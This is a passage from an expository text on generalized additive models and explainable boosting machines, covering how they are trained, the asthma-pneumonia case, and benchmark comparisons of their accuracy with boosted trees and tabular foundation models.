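A generalized additive model (GAM) is like a scoring system, but with a full curve for each input instead of a few point values. To make a prediction, a person or program reads one value from each curve and adds them up. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in 1986, and newer training methods have made them considerably more accurate. Much of the evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes on tabular data now comes from GAMs.

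### The formula and one prediction

A GAM that also has terms for pairs of inputs takes the form

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a constant, f_i is the curve for input x_i, and f_ij is a two-way chart for the pair x_i and x_j, usually drawn as a heat map. The link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. For a numerical outcome, g may leave the prediction unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is normally the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of yes. Insurers often use a logarithm, so each term multiplies the expected cost of a claim. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, treats linear models and scoring systems as special cases of GAMs.

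An invented hospital model that predicts death from pneumonia shows how the terms combine:

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.20 |
| Age | 82 | +0.70 |
| Breathing rate | 32 per minute | +0.55 |
| Blood pressure | 130 | −0.15 |
| Diabetes | Yes | +0.10 |
| Age and breathing rate as a pair | 82 and 32 | +0.20 |
| Total | | −0.80 |

The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 31%. The breakdown is exact, unlike a post hoc explanation, because the model computes its prediction only from these numbers. But the contributions add up in log odds, not percentage points. Being 82 raises the predicted risk from 10% to 18% for a patient whose other terms sum to zero, and from 18% to 31% for this patient.

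Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, call a model "functionally transparent" if it has this form. They limit each term to two inputs because a term with three can't be shown on one ordinary chart.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Older GAMs use splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve out of many small decision trees. It learns in five steps:

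1. The program starts with a constant prediction for everyone.
2. It fits a small tree to the remaining errors, using only the first input, and adds a small fraction of that tree's correction to the input's curve. This fraction is the learning rate.
3. It does the same for the second input, then the third, and so on. After the last input it returns to the first, often for thousands of cycles, until the predictions stop improving on held-out cases.
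4. It repeats the process on resampled versions of the data and averages the resulting curves, which smooths out accidents of any one sample.
5. It keeps these curves fixed, looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors, and fits a chart for each chosen pair in the same way.

Each tree uses one input, so all the trees for age, for example, add up to a single stepped curve. A person can read that curve without looking at the trees.

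The cycling and the low learning rate affect how the model divides credit between similar inputs. Suppose that two inputs are identical and that a full tree on either one would remove all the remaining error. With a learning rate of η, the first input removes a fraction η of the error, and the second removes a fraction η of what is left. Over many cycles, their shares of the total effect approach 1/(2 − η) and (1 − η)/(2 − η). At η = 1 the first input has the whole effect, but at η = 0.01 the split is 50.3% to 49.7%.

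An EBM chooses the pairs with a test called FAST, which Yin Lou and colleagues published in 2013. For each pair, the test splits each input at one threshold, which sorts the cases into four groups, and measures how much a separate constant for each group reduces the remaining squared error. It tries many thresholds and ranks the pairs by their best result. Côté and Côté note that an older method, Grove, finds pairs more accurately but is much slower.

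The exclusive-or example from the previous section shows how the test works. The outcome was yes when exactly one of A and B was yes, and C was a weak clue. Among the curves for single inputs, only the one for C helps predict the outcome, which leaves a total squared error of 48 over the 200 cases. Splitting the cases by A and B reduces the error to about 2, while splitting them by A and C or by B and C does not reduce it. FAST therefore ranks the pair A and B first, although neither input helps predict the outcome on its own.

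Pair terms can greatly improve accuracy. *BAM* (2026) presents a model with 15 two-input terms. On bicycle-rental data, the model beat an EBM without pairs by a large margin and came close to an EBM with them. One likely reason is that busy hours differ between working days and weekends, which separate curves for hour and day cannot represent.

Pairs also make the model take longer to read. The default setting in InterpretML, the standard EBM software, allows five pairs per input. For the 23 columns of the FICO loan data, that means up to 23 curves and 115 heat maps, far more than would fit on Rudin's sheet of paper.

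### Curves from neural networks

A neural additive model (NAM) replaces the trees with one small neural network per input and adds up the networks' outputs. Each network has a single input, so a plot of its output shows everything it does, even though its inner workings may be hard to follow. The basic design has no terms for pairs of inputs. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) explains that a NAM needs separate networks for the categories of an input such as blood type. An EBM can treat such an input as one variable.

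The interpretable generalized additive neural network (IGANN) starts with a linear model, then uses boosting to repeatedly add small neural networks that correct the remaining errors. Training fits only the networks' output weights and leaves their inner weights at random values, which simplifies each step. IGANN's curves are smoother than an EBM's.

Researchers disagree about whether trees or neural networks give more accurate curves. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), a NAM scored higher than an EBM without pairwise terms on five of six datasets, by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. In *ParamBoost* (2026), by contrast, EBMs were among the three methods that consistently outperformed other GAMs, including those built from neural networks. Both papers introduce a new method, and such comparisons depend heavily on how carefully the researchers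 tuned the competing methods.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for GAMs comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted most accurately. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

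The pattern was real, but it resulted from treatment. Doctors considered pneumonia so dangerous for people with asthma that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where most did well. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the care that kept their death rate low. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what others like it the network contained. The team judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

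Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to these records in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, with a GAM that included pair terms. The model had a term for asthma that lowered the predicted risk, and similar terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors could judge each term and set it to zero, or redraw a curve by hand. The model also had plausible curves, such as the one for age, which Fiddler's *A gentle introduction to GA2Ms* reproduces. In it, risk is below average and flat until about 50.

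Editing the trained model is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining. Retraining may shift part of the effect to inputs correlated with asthma, such as other lung conditions, where it is harder to notice.

The case also shows a limit of accuracy as a measure. Patients with asthma did survive more often in the hospital's old records, so correcting the model slightly lowers its test score. The correction would count as a loss in a comparison with a black box on those records, although it could save lives. But it depends on a doctor noticing the term and knowing why it is wrong. In the apartment-pricing experiments, seeing the weights did not help members of the public spot the model's mistakes, though specialists may do better.

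### GAMs against common black boxes

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven GAMs with seven common models on 20 tabular datasets. Tuning all the methods took 68,500 model runs. The paper concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), which presents a spline GAM called CoGA²M, compares GAMs with seven common models. Five of the seven were black boxes: random forests, two programs for gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) and two kinds of neural network. The other two were decision trees and linear or logistic regression. Half of the datasets had yes-or-no outcomes and half had numerical ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe the GAMs' accuracy as competitive with that of the black boxes.

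"No strict trade-off" is close to the weakest form of the claim, that a trade-off is not inevitable. It would still be true if the best GAM trailed the best black box by a point or two on most of the datasets. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further and calls GAMs "technically equivalent" to black boxes. It describes an earlier comparison of five GAMs with six common models on 12 datasets. Small gaps are hard to detect with so few datasets, so competitive results can't establish equivalence.

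Many more results compare GAMs with neural networks. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pooled 143 papers that tested both on a total of 430 real datasets, and found no statistically significant average difference on any of three performance measures. But about 65% of the results lacked details of the network's complexity, so many of the networks may have been small or poorly tuned. Boosted trees also usually do better than ordinary neural networks on tabular data, so they would be a harder test for GAMs.

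Comparisons of EBMs with boosted trees give mixed results. Côté and Côté cite two studies of insurance data in which EBMs predicted about as well as XGBoost or slightly better. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the TabArena ranking from June 2026, covers many kinds of data and places tuned EBMs about 160 rating points below LightGBM, another boosted-tree program.

### A benchmark of interpretable models alone

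Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, asked which interpretable method predicts best. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Their total of 16 methods counts EBMs, IGANN, ordinary decision trees and nearest neighbours twice, because these four handle both kinds of outcome. They tried up to 50 settings for each method on each split of the data, and limited ordinary trees to a depth of six to keep them readable.

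For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. IGANN, symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) and polynomial regression with a penalty that removes terms formed the next group. Ordinary trees, linear models and nearest neighbours did worst. EBMs had a significantly better average rank than symbolic regression, but a test on the scores themselves found no significant difference, so their lead over it is uncertain.

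For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs performed slightly better than the other methods, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, performed clearly worse. The results of the remaining methods overlapped too much to rank them. The researchers also tried to predict which of two methods would do better from features of the dataset, such as its size and how much the classes overlap. This worked for numerical outcomes but mostly failed for yes-or-no outcomes, so an analyst with a classification problem generally has to try several methods.

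The Rashomon argument would lead us to expect this overlap, since quite different kinds of readable model predict about equally well. But the benchmark includes no black-box model, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using any of these models instead. Five methods that tie could all be as accurate as the data allow, or they could all score three points lower than boosted trees.

Some of the interpretable models were slow to train. GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree, took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree method and produced much smaller but slightly less accurate trees. IGANN was the slowest of the methods that ran without a time limit. However, the researchers ran every method on one processor core without a GPU, which puts neural networks such as IGANN at a disadvantage. EBMs were slower than simple trees but much faster than IGANN.

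The choice of settings can also determine such rankings. The researchers who developed IGANN found that it beat EBMs, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's use of EBMs without pair terms.

### Interactions among three or more inputs

A GAM with pairs misses any effect that appears only when three or more inputs combine. If an outcome is yes when an odd number of A, B and C are yes, and all combinations are equally common, then every curve and every pair chart is flat. FAST finds no pairwise interactions, and the model predicts 50% for everyone. A decision tree with eight leaves would predict every case correctly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but less accurate where high-order interactions dominate.

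How often that happens in real tabular data is an empirical question. Joint effects of three inputs usually show up partly in the pairwise terms or single-input curves, so the model captures some of them.

One response is to let a black box find the interactions. A tabular foundation model is a network trained on many tables that predicts on a new one by reading its labelled rows as context. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes TabDistill, a method that uses one such model, TabPFN. The method applies TabPFN to the data, then hides different combinations of inputs for each case and records how the predictions change. A second program identifies which inputs act together. TabDistill passes the combinations that appear in the most cases to an EBM, which learns the charts from the data.

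The finished model takes only the list of combinations from TabPFN, so a person can read it without understanding the network. McTavish and colleagues similarly use boosted trees to choose the thresholds for a small tree.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 inputs, and allowed between one and eight interactions. They ranked nine ways of choosing the interactions, seven of which were versions of their own method. For numerical outcomes, the main version had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for FAST. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranks were 3.1 and 3.8. The advantage was largest with only a few interactions allowed, which is when the model is easiest to read. The ranks do not measure how much accuracy the better choices added.

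The researchers also ranked an EBM with four of these interactions against five other models on small datasets with numerical outcomes. By squared error, TabPFN, the network that had chosen the interactions, came first with an average rank of 1.6, followed by the EBM with 2.4 and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, with 3.3.

TabDistill can select combinations of three inputs, which FAST cannot. This may recover some of the missing accuracy, but the resulting model no longer meets Côté and Côté's standard, because a reader would need a stack of heat maps for each three-input term.

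*GAMformer* (Mueller et al.) gives the pretrained network a larger role. The network, trained only on artificial tables, takes a new dataset and outputs all the curves of a GAM in one pass, without repeatedly correcting errors. On classification benchmarks, GAMformer did about as well as other leading GAMs.

### Different curves for the same predictions

Anyone can see how a GAM reaches a prediction, but its curves may not show how an input relates to the outcome in the world. One reason is that the same model can have more than one set of curves. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) mentions this problem for GAMs with pair terms. An invented health model illustrates it:

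| Term | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | +0.1 |
| Smoker | 0 | +0.1 if yes, −0.1 if no |
| Over 65 | 0 | +0.1 if yes, −0.1 if no |
| Smoker and over 65 as a pair | +0.4 if both, otherwise 0 | +0.1 if the answers agree, −0.1 if they differ |

Both versions add 0.4 for smokers over 65 and nothing for anyone else, but a reader would conclude from version 1 that smoking has no effect of its own and from version 2 that it raises the risk. Software can select one version by applying a convention, for example by requiring each pair term to average zero for every value of either input. If all four combinations are equally common, this convention selects version 2. Under the same convention, the curves would change if older smokers became rarer, even if each person's prediction stayed the same.

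No such convention determines how to divide an effect between closely correlated inputs, such as age and years since leaving school. As with the weights of a linear regression, many divisions fit about equally well, and the training method determines which one the model uses.

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found such disagreements among GAMs with similar accuracy. On the COMPAS records, a spline GAM showed a strong effect of race on the risk of rearrest. A modified EBM, which always grew its next tree on the most informative input instead of cycling through them all, showed none. The spline GAM also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay in jail, while a third GAM, designed to keep curves flat, showed no effect. An official who saw only one of these models could draw a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about bias.

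The modified EBM uses fewer inputs, which most people would find easier to read. But Chang and colleagues argue that it can hide problems, because it may express an effect of race through correlated inputs. It can also do worse for small groups. On census data about 32,561 people, its loss in predicting high incomes was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On COMPAS, its loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants, of whom there were only 31. A sparse model could drop an asthma term in the same way, leaving doctors no term to correct.

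The type of curve a GAM uses also affects whether an analyst can spot problems in the data. In intensive-care records, the predicted risk of death dropped sharply where a measure of oxygen in the blood was exactly 332. Doctors often skip this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The EBM showed the drop, so an analyst could find the cause. The spline GAM could not bend sharply enough to show it and underestimated the risk for patients with values between about 300 and 600. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs that use many inputs, which conflicts with the usual advice to keep a model small.

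Curves can also change when an organisation retrains a model on newer data, as insurers regularly do. Côté and Côté measured this change as the average squared difference between the old and new curves on three public car-insurance datasets. Linear models changed least, provided their numerical inputs were centred, and EBMs offered a compromise between stability and accuracy. Keeping the same training settings between updates made the EBMs' curves considerably more stable, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

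## The measured gap to tree ensembles, neural networks and tabular foundation models

Most comparisons of EBMs with black boxes have used boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. By autumn 2026, however, tabular foundation models were the most accurate methods on the main public benchmark for tabular data. Measuring the gap against boosted trees alone therefore understates how much accuracy is now lost by using an interpretable model.

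### How gradient-boosted trees predict

Like an EBM, a gradient-boosting program starts with the same prediction for every case and adds hundreds or thousands of small trees, each of which corrects a fraction of the remaining errors. Suppose the program starts by predicting the average price, $300,000, for every house, but large new houses near a park sell for $400,000. If the first tree isolates those houses and the fraction is 0.1, the program raises their predicted price by $10,000, which leaves an error of $90,000. After 20 trees that isolate the same houses, about $12,000 of the error remains.

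Unlike a tree in an EBM, an ordinary boosted tree can split on size, then age, then location, so its correction depends on all three. As a result, the trees don't add up to readable curves. The most widely used programs for building such trees are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

### Networks pretrained on artificial tables

A tabular foundation model does nearly all its learning before anyone gives it the table of interest. Pretraining usually repeats three steps:

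1. A program draws a random web of causes and effects, in which each quantity is a random function of the quantities that influence it.
2. It generates rows from this web, keeps some quantities as columns, hides others and chooses one as the outcome.
3. The neural network receives the table with some outcomes missing, predicts them, and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of TabICLv2, an open-source model. The first stage alone uses 32 million tables, in 500,000 steps of 64 tables each.

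The weights then stay fixed. To score new applicants, a bank gives the network its past loans and their outcomes, along with the applicants' details. The network returns a probability for each applicant in a single pass, without training on the bank's data. Each prediction therefore depends on all the past loans as well as the weights, and a person can't follow the weights or how they combine the loans.

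These models developed quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, which makes the TabPFN models, lists each version's size limits. The first version, from 2022, accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. TabPFN v2, published in January 2025, accepted up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns and has 220 million weights. Competing models now include Kumo-Tabular, from Kumo in the United States, and LimiX-2, from StableAI in China.

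### TabArena and its two measures

These models took the lead on TabArena, a benchmark with a public ranking that its maintainers keep up to date. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, image data, datasets whose outcomes came from a fixed formula, and datasets with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training cases. They also removed datasets for which a random split into training and test cases would be unrealistic. Of the 51 datasets, 38 have categories as outcomes and 13 have numbers.

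For most conventional methods, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They reported results for the best single configuration ("tuned") and for a weighted mixture of several configurations ("tuned and ensembled"). In the first results, from 2025, boosted trees were still strong, and the best neural networks matched or beat them after tuning and ensembling. Foundation models led only on small datasets.

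TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system that is best known from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every pair of methods. If one method's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, and a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. Elo counts wins and ignores their margin, so a method that beat another by 0.001 in AUC on every dataset would be rated far above it.

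Improvability measures the margin. evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, the manual of a benchmarking tool, defines it as the average percentage by which a method would have to reduce its error to match the best method on each dataset:

improvability = average of (method's error − best error) / method's error

For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is 1 − AUC. The best method can differ from one dataset to the next, so even the overall leader has some room for improvement. With 99 entries in the ranking, the top method on each dataset also wins partly by chance, which raises every method's figure a little.

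Cheng and colleagues reproduce the ranking as it stood in October 2026. In this selection, every method except the three foundation models is tuned and ensembled:

| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP | Neural network trained on each table | 1,476 | 15.1% |
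| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Interpretable additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | Many trees that vote | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

The top two are nine points apart, but their margins of error are much wider than that, so their order is uncertain. The foundation models are clearly separated from everything else.

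### How far behind the EBM is

The 156-point Elo gap between the EBM and LightGBM means LightGBM should win on about 71% of datasets, but the improvability figures imply that its error is only about 4% lower. This conversion is rough because it treats the averages as if they came from a single dataset. The EBM does badly against Kumo-Tabular on both measures. It should win on fewer than one dataset in 50, and Kumo-Tabular's error is about 17% lower. By the same calculation, the EBM's error is about 17% lower than that of linear models, so it sits roughly midway between the simplest method in the table and the most accurate.

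The EBM also ranks slightly above the random forest, the black box Breiman used to illustrate the conflict he saw between simplicity and accuracy. Their margins of error overlap, so this may be a tie. An additive model now does about as well on typical tabular data as the method Breiman recommended in 2001. The gap has persisted because black boxes have also improved.

The type of outcome also matters. On the 38 datasets with categorical outcomes, LightGBM should beat the EBM about 66% of the time, with an error about 3% lower. On the 13 with numerical outcomes, those figures rise to 89% and 7%. The EBM is therefore closer to boosted trees on the kind of problem Rudin usually discusses, such as predicting whether someone will be arrested or default on a loan.

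The ranking is an imperfect test of interpretable models. Its EBM entry is a mixture of several EBMs, which is harder to read than one. The best single choice of settings performs only slightly worse, with the rating falling to 1,220 and improvability rising to 21.2%. The ranking also has no small decision trees, rule lists or scoring systems, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the simplest models would lose.

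The blog post *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (Mindful Modeler, 2026) points out that researchers from the lab behind TabPFN help run TabArena. That link is unlikely to explain the current ranking, because two other companies' models are ahead of TabPFN-3.5. Cheng and colleagues published the table to promote their own model, which came eleventh. A more serious concern is that developers can keep adjusting their models until they do well on these 51 public datasets. The leads are also smaller on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with harder splits between training and test data.

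### What a 20.6% reduction in error means

Improvability is a relative measure, and most users care about absolute differences. One AUC point here means 0.01. Suppose that the best method reduces the EBM's error by exactly 20.6% on three different problems:

| AUC of the EBM | Error of the EBM | Error of the best method | AUC of the best method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.801 | 5.2 points |
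| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.079 | 0.921 | 2.1 points |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.2 points |

The same relative gap is 25 times as large in absolute terms on the first problem as on the last. An advocate of black boxes could quote the 20.6% for the third problem, where the difference would rarely affect a decision. An advocate of interpretable models could call a gap of 0.2 points typical, although the same relative gap would be 5.2 points on a harder problem.

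The average relative gap of 20.6% can overstate the gap on a noisy problem, because noise limits how far any method can reduce the error. If chance events keep the best possible AUC at 0.78, no method can reduce the error of a model with an AUC of 0.75 by more than 12%, or three points, whereas the average would imply five points. The average may therefore combine large relative gaps on clean data with small ones on noisy data. The published tables do not separate the two, so estimates of the gap on noisy problems have to come from studies of particular fields.

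### Predicting loan defaults

Lending is a good test because the outcomes are noisy and the decisions matter to people. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 datasets about whether borrowers defaulted. The datasets covered between 1,000 and 532,428 loans, and default rates ranged from 7% to 40%. The researchers tuned the conventional methods with 20 trials per test round and ran the foundation models with default settings. These are some of the average results:

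| Method | Type | AUC | Gap to TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 0.764 | |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 0.760 | 0.5 points |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 | 1.5 points |
| T2G-Former | Neural network trained on each table | 0.749 | 1.5 points |
| Random forest | Many trees that vote | 0.739 | 2.6 points |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 0.715 | 5.0 points |

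TabPFN-3 would rank the defaulter as riskier in about 764 of 1,000 pairs of borrowers in which one defaulted and one repaid, compared with 750 for CatBoost and 715 for logistic regression. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and beat CatBoost on 13.

Foundation models had the highest AUC in 57 of the study's 70 test rounds and CatBoost in only four, but CatBoost's average AUC was just 1.5 points below TabPFN-3's. The researchers treated any difference within one AUC point as a practical tie. They calculated a 43% chance that TabPFN-3 and CatBoost are practically tied and a 57% chance that TabPFN-3 is better by more than one point. The chance that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression by that margin was 87%.

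Five points is probably more than a good interpretable model would lose. The researchers tested no EBM, other GAM or small tree, and their logistic regression had neither the curves of an EBM nor the separate points that lenders' scorecards usually give to different ranges of an input. Baesens and colleagues themselves cite several studies of interpretable methods that lost little accuracy. In the widest tables, the researchers also replaced the original columns with at most 99 weighted combinations of them. This makes even a logistic regression hard to interpret, and it may put methods that work column by column at a disadvantage.

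TabPFN-3 is not the strongest foundation model of late 2026. The study did not include TabPFN-3.5, Kumo-Tabular or LimiX-2, so the current gap may be slightly wider.

Two of the 14 datasets were private, and TabPFN-3's largest relative gain over CatBoost was on one of them, so overuse of public benchmarks is less of a concern here. TabPFN-3's advantage was generally larger on smaller datasets.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. Banks also need the predicted default rate to match the true rate, and logistic regression did better at this. Across the datasets, its mean prediction was on average within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset, by an average of 1.4 points. A bank that used those probabilities to decide how much money to hold against losses would hold too little. A separate correction step can fix this,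 and many banks already apply one.

The researchers also predicted how much of a debt the lender loses when a borrower defaults. On seven datasets, TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and linear regression 34%. These gaps are much larger than the gaps for predicting default. Linear regression fits such data poorly because many lenders recover either nearly everything or nearly nothing. The best interpretable model might therefore again do considerably better than linear regression.

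### Have neural networks made a difference on noisy data?

In 2025 Rudin said that neural networks had made almost no difference on noisy tabular problems. The credit results support this claim for networks trained on each table alone. The best of these, T2G-Former, tied with CatBoost, and another, TabNet, had a slightly lower AUC than logistic regression. On TabArena, RealMLP's error is only about 2% lower than LightGBM's.

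Rudin's comment no longer holds for foundation models, which are also neural networks. They took the top four places among 33 methods for predicting loan default, which is clearly a noisy outcome, since even the best method reached an AUC of only 0.764. Their lead was larger in predicting the size of losses, where nearly half of the variation remained unexplained. Rudin made the comment at about the time these models first became serious competitors to boosted trees, and later developments made it outdated.

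A weaker version of her view is still defensible. On default prediction, the best neural network improved on boosted trees by 1.5 AUC points, a gain small enough for some users to ignore. A large lender might well pay for it, while a court might prefer a model it can publish. But the lead over boosted trees is only part of what an interpretable model gives up, and the credit study doesn't show how much an EBM would lose.

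Foundation models might also do worse on the noisiest tables because of their training data. TabICLv2 trains on artificial tables, after a filter removes those whose outcomes are too hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues use the same kind of filter and warn that their model may therefore do worse on real data with weak signals, which is common. The credit results show no sign of this weakness in TabICLv2, but even the hardest credit datasets may contain more signal than the discarded tables.

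### Simple rules that imitate the networks

Studies of how tabular foundation models work suggest that at least their last step is fairly simple, which gives people more hope of understanding them or matching them with something simpler. In an early experiment, described in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) gave the first TabPFN one labelled example of each class. When he averaged 32 runs, the model mostly assigned each new case to the class of the nearest example. He also found that the model could not detect repeating patterns such as waves.

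Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined the internal computations of later models on 49 classification datasets. TabPFN v2 processes a table in 12 layers. In one of the last layers, it gives each labelled row a weight for each new case, and nearly all the weight falls on a few rows. The researchers replaced everything after that point with a vote in which each row's label counts in proportion to its weight. The vote had an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 85.4% for the full model. When they gave every row the same weight, accuracy fell to about the level of always guessing the most common class.

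TabICLv2 follows a different rule. It converts each row into a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged these lists for each class. Assigning a new case to the class with the nearest average was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the full model. Applying the weighted vote to TabICLv2 instead reduced its accuracy by 40 points. For numerical outcomes, no simple rule reproduced TabICLv2's predictions.

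Much of the networks' depth also appears unnecessary. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the main processing layers in eight models with a single linear calculation. Across 163 benchmark datasets, the median loss was at most 0.2 AUC points for every model. When they kept only one layer, the largest average loss among six of the models was on a puzzle whose outcome follows an exact logical rule. This fits Rudin's distinction between noisy and certain outcomes, since depth mattered most where there was no noise. Neither study covers Kumo-Tabular or LimiX-2.

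The foundation models are still not interpretable. Nearest neighbours, which compares cases on their original columns, is easy to understand but not very accurate. Its TabArena rating of 993 is close to that of linear models, and its AUC of 0.714 on loan defaults was about the same as logistic regression's. The foundation models' advantage therefore seems to come largely from a better measure of which cases are alike, and that measure is spread across millions of weights. With a model like TabPFN v2, a bank could show a rejected applicant the past loans that counted most in the decision, but it could not explain why the network treated those borrowers as similar.

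## Whether the gap widens with more data

An interpretable model that matches a black box when both are trained on a thousand loans may fall behind when both are trained on a million. More training data reduces estimation error but not approximation error, so it should help a flexible model class more than an interpretable one.

### Where the learning curves cross

A learning curve shows how a method's error falls as the number of training cases, n, grows. In simple settings, estimation error is roughly proportional to 1/n. For a linear regression with p weights, for example, it is about p/n times the noise variance.

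Suppose that a simple class has an approximation error of one percentage point and an estimation error of 2,000/n points. A flexible class has no approximation error but an estimation error of 10,000/n points. These numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern. The gap between the two learned models is

(1 + 2,000/n) − 10,000/n = 1 − 8,000/n

The table gives each model's excess error in percentage points. The last two columns use 3,000/n instead of 10,000/n to show the effect pretraining might have, since a pretrained network has already learned from other tabular datasets which patterns are common.

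| Training cases | Simple model | Flexible model | Gap | Pretrained flexible model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 | 20.0 | −15.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 10.0 | −7.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 80,000 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 800,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Without pretraining, the curves cross at 8,000 cases. The gap then widens towards 1 point, the approximation error of the simple class, but never exceeds it. Most of the widening happens by 80,000 cases, when the gap is already 0.9 points. With pretraining, the curves cross at 1,000 cases.

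The crossing point is the difference between the two estimation-error coefficients divided by the simple class's approximation error. A richer interpretable class with the same coefficient as the simple class but an approximation error of 0.1 points would be more accurate than the first flexible model until 80,000 cases, and would never be less accurate by more than 0.1 points.

More data does not necessarily widen the gap. If pretraining reduced the flexible model's estimation error to 1,500/n, below that of the simple model, the gap would be 1 + 500/n. The flexible model would be more accurate at every sample size, but its advantage would shrink as n grew. A pretrained network may also have its own approximation error, because its weights stay fixed no matter how large the new table is.

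Real learning curves are less regular. The estimation error of flexible methods often falls more slowly than 1/n, so the curves cross at a larger sample size. But a well-tuned boosted model stays small when data are scarce, so it seldom does as badly on 1,000 cases as the flexible model in the table.

### More rows and more columns

Outcome noise sets a minimum error rate that more rows cannot reduce. If chance alone makes the best possible rule wrong in 25% of cases, the error of the flexible model in the example levels off at 25% and that of the simple one at 26%. Random flips of the outcome also narrow the gap. At a flip rate of 0.2, an approximation error of one point becomes 0.6 points. Even if the estimation terms stayed the same, the two models' errors would cross at about 13,300 cases instead of 8,000, and the gap would never exceed 0.6 points. So if a bank keeps adding loans with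 the same columns, the gap should stop growing.

New columns, unlike new rows, can lower the error of the best possible rule. Suppose a lender adds monthly bank transactions and that error falls to 20%. If the new information matters mainly in combination with the old, the best simple model might improve only to 22%, and the gap on unlimited data would double from one point to two. A new column can also narrow the gap. An additive model without pair terms may represent the ratio of debt to income poorly, but it needs only a single curve if the ratio is supplied as a column.

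### Earlier studies of sample size

Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, plotted learning curves for both methods on 36 datasets. Logistic regression tended to do better on small training sets and trees on large ones, and on many datasets the curves crossed. The result also depended on noise. Logistic regression usually did better where neither method reached an AUC of about 0.8, and trees usually did better where the outcome was easier to predict. The trees in that study could grow very large, so they were the flexible model in the comparison. An optimal eight-leaf tree would have been closer to the simple model. In the electricity price data of van der Linden and colleagues, larger CART trees overtook such a tree only after 10,000 cases.

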